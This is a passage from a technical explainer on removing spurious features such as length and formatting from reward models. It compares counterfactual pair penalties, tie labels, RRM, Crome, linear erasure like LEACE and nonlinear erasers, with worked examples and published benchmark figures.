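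Both versions compare scores across prompts, so they can miss a length bias within each prompt. The preference loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so training can shift all the scores for one prompt by the same amount without changing the loss. Suppose that for one prompt, responses of 100 and 200 words score 1 and 2, and that for another, responses of 200 and 300 words score 0 and 1. The average score is 1 at every length, although the longer response scores one point higher on both prompts. A test of averages would miss this bias, but a Gaussian MMD would still detect the wider spread of scores at 200 words.

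### Penalising score differences within pairs

With counterfactual pairs, training can directly penalise violations of counterfactual invariance. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) adds the average of |g(x) − g(x′)| to a classifier's loss, where g is the output before it becomes a probability and x′ is a copy of x that mentions a different identity. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) groups photographs of the same person and penalises the variance of the predictions within each group. For a group of two, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the two predictions. Only a small fraction of the images need to belong to such groups.

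*reWordBench* (2025) applies the idea to a reward model trained on human ratings. Where s is the rating of response y, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the loss is the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10 in most experiments. Simply adding the paraphrase to the training data with the same rating gives (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)² instead. If m is the average of the two scores, this equals

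2(m − s)² + ½ (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Ordinary data augmentation already includes a pair penalty, but at a fixed weight. An explicit penalty lets the developer raise that weight and use unlabelled responses, since it doesn't need a rating for every pair.

### Adding labelled pairs

Developers can also leave the loss almost unchanged and add comparisons to the data. A preference label teaches the model that one response should win, and a tie label that neither should. For a tied pair whose scores differ by Δ, the loss is

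−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest at Δ = 0. It is approximately Δ²/8 plus a constant for small differences, and it grows in proportion to |Δ| for large ones.

Adding pairs in which the longer response loses can reverse a length bias, while adding tied pairs can only shrink it towards zero. In the invented preference set, the longer response won six of the ten comparisons in which only length was visible, which gave length a weight of 0.41. Adding two comparisons of the same kind in which the longer response loses brings the weight to 0. Adding six brings it to −0.51, so the model penalises length. If ten tied pairs that differ only in length are added instead, the weight falls to 0.20.

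Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, build new comparisons without rewriting anything. They separate what makes a response suit its prompt from artifacts, which are features such as length or bold type that don't depend on the prompt. If the two always go together, preference data can't reveal which one drives the choices. So they borrow responses from other, randomly chosen prompts and label the new comparisons by rule:

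- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't, the one that belongs wins.
- If neither belongs, the result is a tie.

A long, bold-faced response that won under its own prompt now loses under another, so responses with those features no longer win as a rule. Liu and colleagues argue that this removes the causal link from artifacts to preferences. The added comparisons may push a real network away from artifacts, and RRM did improve benchmark accuracy, but they don't guarantee invariance, because a biased model can satisfy all the added labels. Suppose a model gives every off-topic response 0 points, and every on-topic response 5 points plus 0.41 for each hundred words. On-topic responses then beat off-topic ones with a probability above 99%, and off-topic responses tie with each other, but the length bias among on-topic responses is unchanged.

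Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses both preference labels and tie labels. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. These pairs get preference labels. Other pairs appear under an unrelated question and get tie labels. The total loss is the preference loss plus λ times the tie loss, with λ = 1. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens the influence of spurious attributes, with Crome, which strengthens the influence of the attributes that should count. Neither method requires the developer to list the spurious attributes in advance, but neither targets a particular one. Crome's unrelated questions also leave the same loophole as RRM's borrowed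 responses.

### When only the head is retrained, the pair penalty is a form of erasure

Suppose a developer freezes every layer below the reward head and retrains only the head's weights w. From here on, let d be the difference between the final hidden states of the two versions in a counterfactual pair. Their scores differ by w·d, so training with a squared pair penalty minimises

L(w) + λ E[(w·d)²]

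where L is the preference loss. The penalty is zero only if w·d = 0 for every pair, outside cases of probability zero. As λ grows, any other w becomes too expensive, and the solution approaches the best w among those orthogonal to every direction that d takes.

Erasure can reach the same result. Let P be the orthogonal projection that deletes all those directions from h, and let u be a head refitted on the edited states. Its score is u·(Ph), which equals (Pu)·h, and Pu is orthogonal to every d. Conversely, any w orthogonal to every d gives the same score before and after the edit, because w·h = w·(Ph). Both procedures minimise the same loss over the same set of scoring rules, so they produce the same reward model.

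Difference-of-means projection deletes much less. With matched pairs, the difference-of-means direction δ is the average of d, and the penalty splits into two terms:

E[(w·d)²] = (w·δ)² + Var(w·d)

Deleting δ removes the first term and leaves the second. Suppose adding a list moves h by (2, 1) on how-to questions and by (2, −1) on personal ones, and the two are equally common. The average is (2, 0), so difference-of-means projection deletes the first coordinate. A head with positive weight on the second coordinate still scores lists higher on how-to questions and lower on personal ones. A very strong pair penalty stops the head from using either coordinate, so the head also loses any useful information in the second. Fein and colleagues delete only the average direction and keep the original head, so theirs is the smallest edit of these.

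*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in linear regression with an infinitely strong penalty, this restriction gives an expected excess error of (p − q)σ²/N. Here N is the number of training examples, p is the number of input dimensions, q is the number of dimensions the edits span, and σ² is the noise variance. Plain augmentation with the same edits gives an expected excess error between this value and pσ²/N. For example, with 50 examples, 30 input dimensions, edits that span 20 dimensions and a noise variance of 1, the error is 0.2 with the penalty and between 0.2 and 0.6 with plain augmentation. The benefit depends on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged.

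Real rewrites are noisy, so the difference d points in a slightly different direction for each pair. A few thousand pairs could span the whole hidden state of a typical model, and an infinite penalty would then force the weights w to zero and give every response the same score. A finite λ avoids this. With squared-error loss and white hidden states, the penalty divides the unpenalized weight along each principal direction of the differences by 1 + λv, where v is the mean square of d in that direction. If λ = 10, a direction in which the pairs differ strongly (v = 4) keeps about 2% of its weight, and one with only slight rewriting noise (v = 0.01) keeps about 91%. The pair penalty is therefore a graded version of erasure, and λ determines how much it removes.

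Yang and colleagues also recommend a finite λ when edits sometimes change the correct label. In their image-classification experiments, accuracy was 68.6% at λ = 1, about 70.5% at λ = 5 and 10, and 68.7% at λ = 20. Plain augmentation gave 69.4%, so of these four values, only 5 and 10 improved on it.

### Training the whole network

The main advantage of counterfactual training over a linear edit comes from also updating the lower layers. The network can then learn new features instead of only deleting existing directions. For example, it can learn a feature that measures how clearly an answer presents its steps, whether or not it uses a list. It can also remove nonlinear traces of the concept that no projection would remove.

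Training the layers that produce h gives a weaker guarantee for new edits than freezing them. If those layers are frozen and w is orthogonal to every training difference, the score is also unaffected by any new edit that moves h within the span of those differences. A network that changes its own features can learn to give both members of each training pair the same score and still respond to the concept elsewhere, so the training directly enforces invariance only for the edits it includes. For deep classifiers, Yang and colleagues' guarantee requires predictions to match on the training edits and to stay consistent under small changes to the network's weights across a large set of unlabelled examples.

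In practice, some of the invariance carries over to changes not used in training. The *reWordBench* experiments used only paraphrases in training, then tested the model on a wide range of other changes, such as typos and irrelevant added text. On chat prompts, paraphrasing lowered a standard model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and the penalised model's by 1.4. The other changes lowered it by 15.9 and 8.3 points. The penalised model's drop on these other changes was therefore roughly half the standard model's, but still several times larger than its own drop on paraphrases. The penalised model was also less accurate on unmodified chat prompts, at 90.5% against 93.6%.

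### Why true counterfactuals are hard to make

Exact counterfactual pairs are nearly impossible to construct for length. Halving an answer usually removes a reason, an example or a qualification, and requiring equal scores then teaches the model to give no credit for the missing content. Padding an answer with filler preserves the content but makes it more tedious to read, so labeling that pair a tie may also be wrong.

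Srivastava and colleagues consider exact text counterfactuals intractable. Even a paraphrase can change the substance of an answer, because style and content influence each other. This is one reason they prefer to pair existing answers with unrelated questions, which requires no rewriting of style.

Rewriting models also introduce changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. The error in a single rewrite is

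r(x, rewrite) − r(x, true counterfactual)

and nobody can calculate it, because the true counterfactual is missing. Their solution is the double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues also use to measure bias: a second rewrite reverses the first, and the comparison leaves out the original's score.

One of their film reviews shows the effect. It was full of typos, which should affect its score, and began with a vowel, which should be irrelevant. A reward model gave it −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests that the initial vowel lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel and also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them with each other removes the difference in typos and shows no effect from the vowel.

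Reber and colleagues then added typos at different rates to reviews that began with a vowel. The estimates from raw averages and single rewrites grew steadily less accurate as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the double-rewrite method also gave a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses. Some of what researchers have called length bias may therefore reflect other differences between long and short responses. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

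The method provably estimates the average effect correctly under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not interact with the concept's. Typo correction plausibly meets both assumptions. Changes of length probably fail the first, since shortening removes information and lengthening adds it. A second rewrite can cancel the effects of the rewriting model's spelling and house style, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of the content added or removed with it.

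The correction is also better suited to erasure than to a pair penalty. A side effect that is the same in both rewrites cancels in every pair, but one that varies at random cancels only on average. That is enough to estimate a difference-of-means direction, because the direction is itself an average. A pair penalty squares each difference before averaging, so the random side effects of the two rewrites add up, and the reward model learns to ignore the features they affect as well.

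## One worked example: what each method does when better answers are also longer

Erasing length and making a score invariant to length produce different reward models when better answers tend to be longer. An example with two invented numbers per answer shows how large the difference can be.

Let q be an answer's quality and z its length, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The correlation exists because better answers need more words: z = 0.5q + e, where e is unrelated to quality. Adding words to an answer does not improve it. The final hidden state is h = (q, z), the true reward is q, and the trained reward model has learned the biased score

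r = q + 0.6z

A positive correlation between quality and length is realistic. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. When they pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, adding length but no information, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Extra detail did help, as human judges preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, but preferred its concise answers to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time. Some of that preference may reflect the judges' own bias towards length. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard case of a partly informative feature, since a longer answer can be more comprehensive but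 may also contain more hedging or flattery.

### The biased model

The variance of r is 1 + 0.36 + 2(0.6)(0.5) = 1.96, so its standard deviation is 1.4. Its covariance is 1.3 with quality and 1.1 with length. Dividing by 1.4 gives a correlation of 0.929 with quality and 0.786 with length.

If two answers are drawn independently, a score whose correlation with quality is ρ ranks them correctly with probability

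1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The biased model's overall accuracy is 87.9%. The better answer is also the longer one in two thirds of pairs, and the model gets all of these right. Its accuracy on the remaining third is only 63.7%.

### Erasing length from a pool of ordinary answers

Suppose a developer measures the length of many ordinary answers and applies LEACE, the smallest affine edit that achieves linear guardedness. The covariance of h with length is (0.5, 1). LEACE subtracts from each coordinate the part that length predicts, which leaves (q − 0.5z, 0). The original reward head then gives

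r′ = q − 0.5z

In the pooled data, the biased score rises by 1.1 points for each standard deviation of length. Of this, 0.6 comes from the model's weight on length and 0.5 from longer answers being better. LEACE removes the full 1.1 points.

The new score has zero correlation with length, as intended, but its correlation with quality falls to 0.866 and its accuracy to 83.3%, making the edited model less accurate than the biased one. Between two answers of equal quality, the edited model subtracts half a point for each extra standard deviation of length. Suppose answer A has quality 1 and length 2, and answer B has quality 0.5 and length 0.5. The biased model correctly scores A higher, by 2.2 to 0.8, but the edited model scores B higher, by 0.25 to 0. All of the edited model's mistakes are in pairs where the better answer is longer, and its accuracy on those pairs is 75%.

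Other methods that use the pooled data give the same ranking:

- **Difference-of-means projection.** The average difference between long and short answers points along (0.5, 1), because quality rises by half a unit for each unit of length. Deleting that direction gives q + 0.6z − (1.1/1.25)(0.5q + z) = 0.56(q − 0.5z).
- **SPLINCE.** This edit also preserves the covariance between h and quality. The score becomes 1.73(q − 0.5z).
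- **A strict independence penalty with a linear head.** The score w₁q + w₂z has covariance 0.5w₁ + w₂ with length. For normal variables, independence requires this to be zero, so w₂ = −0.5w₁.

The differences in scale don't affect accuracy or best-of-N selection. They can affect reinforcement learning, because two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note. Refitting the reward head after any of these edits wouldn't help, because the edited state contains only one number, q − 0.5z, and no function of it can rank more than 83.3% of pairs correctly.

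*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that the goal of equal averages causes the problem, whichever eraser is used. In the example, two thirds of longer-than-average answers are of above-average quality, compared with one third of shorter ones. A score that ignores length and gives good answers one point more than bad ones therefore gives long answers a third of a point more than short ones on average. Linear guardedness forbids this gap. A linear score that still tracks quality has to cancel it, either by taking points off long answers or by separating good from bad answers by different amounts in the two groups. The paper also predicts how much accuracy global erasure would lose for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and its predictions track the measured losses.

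Pooled erasure can even introduce a bias. If the original score had been exactly q, LEACE would have changed it to q − 0.5z. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a similar failure with null-space projection. In their two-dimensional example, a classifier predicts profession without using gender. A second classifier, trained to detect gender, also uses some information about profession, so removing its direction makes the profession classifier depend on gender. They prove that this can happen even when the gender features alone would be enough to detect gender perfectly.

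### Defining length by edited pairs

Now suppose the developer has perfect counterfactual pairs, in which the two versions have the same quality but different lengths. Their hidden states differ only along (0, 1). A strict pair penalty forces the head's weight on z to zero, so the score is proportional to q and ranks all answers correctly by quality. The score's correlation with length is still 0.5, because better answers are longer.

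Erasure can produce the same result. Deleting the paired difference (0, 1) from h leaves (q, 0), and the original head then gives a score of q. The four combinations compare as follows:

| Data that define length | Edit the activations | Retrain the linear head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled long and short answers | q − 0.5z, 83.3% accuracy | q − 0.5z, 83.3% accuracy |
| Perfect edited pairs | q, 100% accuracy | q, 100% accuracy |

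The choice between editing and retraining makes no difference in this example, while the choice of data changes accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. The method will matter somewhat in a real network, because retraining can also change the lower layers. Even so, the developer's more important decision may be how the data define the concept.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe the difference geometrically. If each answer is a point with content on one axis and length on the other, ordinary answers lie along a curve, and moving along it changes both. A counterfactual edit has to move an answer off the curve to change only its length. Kim, Oh and Lee make these edits by adding or removing filler and redundant sentences, and use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged.

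The length direction that Fein and colleagues delete also comes from matched pairs of answers. They say their target is to have no reward differences due to length when correctness is held fixed, "not global length neutrality". This target corresponds to the second row of the example's table.

Quality labels can partly replace edited pairs. He et al. propose a version of LEACE that removes the differences associated with a concept separately within each class of the task label. If the developer could measure q exactly and compare only answers of equal quality, length would be the only difference left, and the edited score would again rank answers by q. If each answer is labelled only as above or below average, quality still varies with length inside each class, and the edited score ranks answers by q − 0.22z, with 93.4% accuracy. He et al. tested their method on chest X-rays, where the task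 was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. For linear classifiers, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that ordinary LEACE had lost.

Regression-based corrections also depend on what the developer controls for. Regressing the biased score on length alone gives a coefficient of 1.1, and subtracting 1.1z gives the LEACE result. Regressing it on both length and quality gives a coefficient of 0.6 for length, and subtracting 0.6z gives q. Lamparth and colleagues point out that existing corrections of this kind remove a statistical association, which may not be the effect of length itself.

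Hu and colleagues' data include a practical example of the first kind of correction, the length-controlled win rate. This widely used score for comparing language models removes the length term from a regression model of a judge's choices. It gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, although human judges had preferred them only 10.8% of the time. The uncorrected rate, 16.0%, was much closer to the human figure.

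### When quality and length are less closely related

If quality and length are uncorrelated, the average difference between long and short answers is the same as the paired difference, (0, 1), and all the methods give a score proportional to q. The gap between them grows with the correlation:

| Correlation of quality and length | Biased model | Pooled erasure | Perfect pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
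| 0 | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 84.6% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 92.4% | 70.5% | 100% |

With a weight of 0.6 on length, pooled erasure improves accuracy only if the correlation is below about 0.4. Erasure helps more when the bias is stronger. At a correlation of 0.5, it improves accuracy when the model weights length more heavily than quality. Pooled data may therefore be good enough when the concept is almost uncorrelated with quality or the model is severely biased.

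### When rewriting also changes quality

The perfect score for paired methods depends on perfect pairs. Suppose that each time the rewriting model lengthens an answer by one standard deviation, it also changes the quality by s. The paired difference is then (s, 1), and both the pair penalty and the projection rank answers by

q − sz

If rewriting adds useful content, with s = 0.5, the paired methods match the pooled result of 83.3% accuracy. If rewriting adds tedious padding, with s = −0.3, the model ranks answers by q + 0.3z, keeps half its length bias, and is 92.9% accurate. At s = −0.6, the biased model already gives both versions the same score, so the training pairs show no bias and neither method changes the model. In this example, the paired methods are more accurate than the pooled ones when s is between −1 and 0.5.

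Even perfect length edits can change quality if length is one of its causes. Suppose q = 0.5z + e, because extra words bring extra information. The pooled data have the same variances and correlation as before, but lengthening an answer by one standard deviation now raises its quality by 0.5, so strict counterfactual invariance requires the score q − 0.5z. A developer can't tell from the pooled data whether length affects quality. The score should be q if it doesn't, but if it does, it is doubtful that length is spurious.

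### When people want longer answers

So far, the true reward has been q alone. Suppose people also value length for its own sake, so that the true reward is q + 0.3z. The biased model then ranks 95.0% of pairs correctly, the paired methods 92.9% and the pooled methods 76.3%. The best correction would halve the weight on length, and neither full erasure nor full invariance does that.

The right weight may also vary between prompts. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that a request for an open-ended explanation calls for more length than a narrow factual question. They grouped test comparisons into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and tested several reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. One used ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality and pushes the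 correlation between the quality score and length towards zero.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

ODIN made far fewer errors on length-neutral pairs but more than twice as many on length-sensitive ones. LEACE similarly shifted errors from one kind of pair to the other in the example.

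Bu and colleagues' own adaptive model has one head for quality, trained to have no correlation with length, and another for length. A third head uses the prompt to set how much of the length score to add back. In the worked example, adding 0.5z to q − 0.5z restores q exactly, so removing length from one score loses nothing if the model keeps it elsewhere. On the real data, the adaptive model's final score had almost no overall correlation with length (−0.02), so its advantage over ODIN probably comes from using length differently for different prompts. It improves on the ordinary model by only one percentage point. The test also treats the annotators' choices as correct, so if the annotators were biased towards length, a reward model could gain accuracy by sharing that bias.

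## Can an erased concept be recovered? Evidence from probing studies

Linear erasure can leave a concept completely recoverable by a nonlinear predictor. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x and y. Half the responses are plain and lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the other half are formatted and lie evenly around a circle of radius 3, with both circles centred on the origin. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the state already meets the condition for linear guardedness, and LEACE would leave every point unchanged. A logistic regression trained to predict style ends up with zero weights and is right half the time. A probe that can also use squares classifies every response correctly by computing x² + y², which is 1 for plain responses and 9 for formatted ones.

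Deleting a whole coordinate does little to stop such a probe. If only x remains, a probe that classifies a response as formatted whenever x lies outside the range from −1 to 1 is still right 89% of the time. A nonlinear edit that divides each point by its distance from the origin works better. It puts both groups on the same circle, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart, and it keeps the angle, which may contain information about quality.

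### Early recoveries

Researchers usually check erasure by training a new probe on the edited states and measuring how much more accurate it is than always guessing the most common value. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows why the probe has to be new. In that study, networks were trained to classify tweets, for example by sentiment, while a second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the hidden state. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance. But a new classifier trained afterwards on the hidden states still predicted the attribute well above chance, so the information had not been removed.

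A year later, in *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg examined word vectors from which other researchers had deleted a gender direction. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, trained a kernel classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier was about 89% accurate on the debiased vectors, compared with 98% on the originals. Ravfogel and colleagues reported a similar result when they introduced INLP. On gendered word vectors, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 49%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85%.

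An obvious next step was to apply linear erasure to nonlinear features of the states, such as squares and products. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this kernelised erasure guards the concept only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. For instance, two groups edited to have the same average squares can still differ in their average fourth powers. On dialect and gender benchmarks, the best earlier erasers that Akbari and colleagues tested, including kernelised ones, left the concept predictable at 8 to 14 points above chance.

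### How much linear erasure leaves in recent models

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, took states from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and erased one of three concepts: sycophancy, a person's gender in the biographies dataset, or whether a response was safe according to PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset. A newly trained neural probe still beat the majority guess by an average of about 18 percentage points after LEACE and about 14 after INLP.

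The results behind these averages vary widely between concepts. Avitan and colleagues followed LEACE with a second edit, which deleted the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most. Unequal variance also distinguishes the groups in the two-circle example. The second edit halved the probe's average lead to about 9 points. The probe could then recover almost nothing about sycophancy, but it still had a lead of 14.8 points on gender and 11.5 on safety. It would therefore be unwise to assume, without testing, that a concept like list formatting is mostly linear.

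### How nonlinear erasers work

To stop every probe, an edit has to give the states the same distribution in each group, not only the same average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* does this with a projection method called LEOPARD. LEOPARD uses gradient descent to select which directions to keep, minimizing the MMD between the groups' edited states. MMD is the distance between distributions that Wang, Zhao and colleagues use in their independence penalty. The developer sets the number of directions in advance, and keeping fewer erases more. The paper covers only concepts with separate categories, so a developer would have to sort length into bins.

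*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) introduces KRaM, a method that handles continuous concepts directly. KRaM trains a network to move examples with similar values of the concept apart, so that closeness no longer indicates a shared value. The states must keep roughly their original total volume. If they could expand freely, groups of examples with similar values would spread out, but a curved boundary could still separate them. Shrinking the volume would make the groups overlap, but it would also make examples harder to tell apart in every other respect.

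Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the state and functions of the concept, and with suitable function families it is zero only if the two are independent. Each round has two steps:

1. A small network transforms the states to lower their HSIC with the concept, while keeping it high with the original states and, if available, with the task labels.
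2. An eigenvalue calculation finds functions of the new states that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with the concept. Their values become the input to the next round.

When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the rounds, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, trains a neural probe to predict the concept and moves each state in a direction that weakens the prediction. It allows only directions in which nearby unedited states also vary, and each move covers at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. The idea is that states which stay close to natural ones keep more of their other information. MANCE runs 60 rounds of moves and trains a new probe every eight rounds. In a version without the restriction, the final probe scored 6 to 10 points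 above the majority guess, compared with at most 1.6 points for the strongest variant of the full method.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the state h into a code, and a decoder has to rebuild h from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain the concept, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so. The training loss is

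average of |h − decoder(code, concept)|² + λ · HSIC(code, concept)

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept across the whole population, no predictor can recover the concept from the code. The code also keeps as much information about h as any concept-free code could. The theorem assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which is doubtful for length. In practice, training minimises an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, reconstruction is never perfect, and the optimisation can stop at a poor solution. Probes and statistical tests are therefore still the evidence that a particular trained autoencoder has erased a concept.

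### Why a probe at chance proves little

Akbari and colleagues found a case in which probes failed to detect information that was still there. After one round of erasure with a four-layer network, their neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached about 80% on the same states. They then reduced the number of dimensions with Obliviator's eigenvalue step and retrained the neural probes, which did about as well as the support vector machine. The neural probes had failed at first because they were hard to train on the states before this reduction.

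Akbari and colleagues try to recover the erased concept from each edited representation with ten different probes and report the highest accuracy. Three of the probes are neural networks with two hidden layers, started from different random seeds, and seven are support vector machines with different settings. They also check whether a deeper network can fit its own training data. A flexible probe can usually memorise a training set even when it learns nothing that generalises, so training accuracy near chance is better evidence that the groups overlap than low test accuracy is. After erasure with Obliviator, the deeper network's training accuracy fell close to chance.

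The results for MANCE rest on a weaker test. Avitan and colleagues use a neural network both to guide the erasure and to evaluate it, so their evaluation could miss a trace that only a kernel classifier would find. For each setting, they also take the rounds that keep the loss of accuracy on a control task within a limit and report the one with the lowest leakage on the test data. This selection probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

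Their comparison with Obliviator shows how much such limits matter. When the loss of control accuracy was limited to one percentage point, Obliviator did not bring the gender probe to chance on any of the 13 models, although Akbari and colleagues report complete erasure. The two findings are compatible, because Akbari and colleagues let the erasure run until the probes were near chance, regardless of how much it harmed performance on the main task.

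Different measures of recoverability can also rank methods differently. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports both probe accuracy and description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the concept. On the biographies, a probe predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM, an earlier method, and with 54.1% after LEOPARD. But by description length, gender was harder to extract after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after LEOPARD (194 kilobits).

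### What nonlinear erasure costs

The downside is clearest in the biographies dataset, where the concept is gender and the task is to predict one of 28 professions. The figures below are for BERT. The first five rows come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. The last three are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
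| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives an accuracy of about 53.5%. R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to about that level, while lowering profession accuracy by 0.2 points. Reducing nonlinear probes to the same level lowered profession accuracy by between 6 and 29 points. Even the milder LEOPARD edit deletes 618 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, whereas linear erasure needs to delete one.

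Better methods have reduced the loss of task accuracy from erasure, and the autoencoder's lead is large enough that differences in testing are unlikely to explain it. The loss also depends on the model. With states from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the autoencoder kept 76.3% profession accuracy at about 57% gender accuracy, while Obliviator kept between 50% and 70%.

Removing a concept lowers task accuracy less when the concept is less closely tied to the task. In a balanced set of tweets, KRaM lowered accuracy at predicting dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Akbari and colleagues varied the balance. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing dialect accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, the same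 degree of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. Preference data in which longer answers usually win is similarly skewed, though less severely.

Removing the last traces of a concept takes the most computation. On frozen BERT states, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance. Developers who can accept probe accuracy a few points above chance may avoid much of this computation and some of the loss in task accuracy.

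### The limits of perfect erasure

Perfect erasure is possible in principle, but there is a limit to what can survive it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the limit for states that can take finitely many values, each of which belongs to only one value of the concept. If X is the original state, A the concept and Z an edited state that contains no information about A, then

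I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of response: plain and correct, plain and wrong, formatted and correct, and formatted and wrong. Telling them apart takes two bits, one of which is the formatting, so a perfectly erased state can keep at most one bit. An edit reaches this limit if it merges the two correct kinds into one state and the two wrong kinds into another. But an edit that merges plain correct responses with formatted wrong ones, and plain wrong responses with formatted correct ones, also keeps one bit. It erases formatting just as perfectly, but the reward model can no longer tell correct responses from wrong ones, so an edit can reach the limit without keeping any information useful for judging quality.

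*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* constructs edits that reach the limit when the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. When every state within a group is equally likely, any one-to-one matching between the groups reaches the limit, including the harmful one above. A reward model developer would need to match responses by quality, which requires quality labels or counterfactual pairs. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. The method also requires each state's probability, which developers can only estimate for real hidden states with thousands of dimensions.

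When quality is correlated with the concept, perfect erasure necessarily reduces accuracy. In the worked example of quality and length, the longer of two answers is better two thirds of the time. If the edited states contain no information about length, the model must score the first answer higher at the same rate, r, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. But the first answer is better in 2/3 of the pairs where it is longer and in 1/3 of those where it is shorter. The error rates in the two cases are therefore at least |2/3 − r| and |1/3 − r|. These sum to at least 1/3, so the average error is at least 1/6 and accuracy can't exceed 83.3%.

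LEACE already reaches exactly 83.3% in that example. A more powerful eraser fitted to the same pooled answers could not remove more of the bias or rank more pairs correctly. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2022) proves a general bound of this kind.

Simai and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with three hidden variables, one of which they made increasingly dependent on the concept. A probe for the concept performed at chance throughout. As this dependence grew, the related variable became harder to recover from the code, while the two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable.

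### When a probe picks up the task instead

A probe can also mislead in the opposite direction by predicting the concept from task features, as in Kumar and colleagues' gender and profession example.

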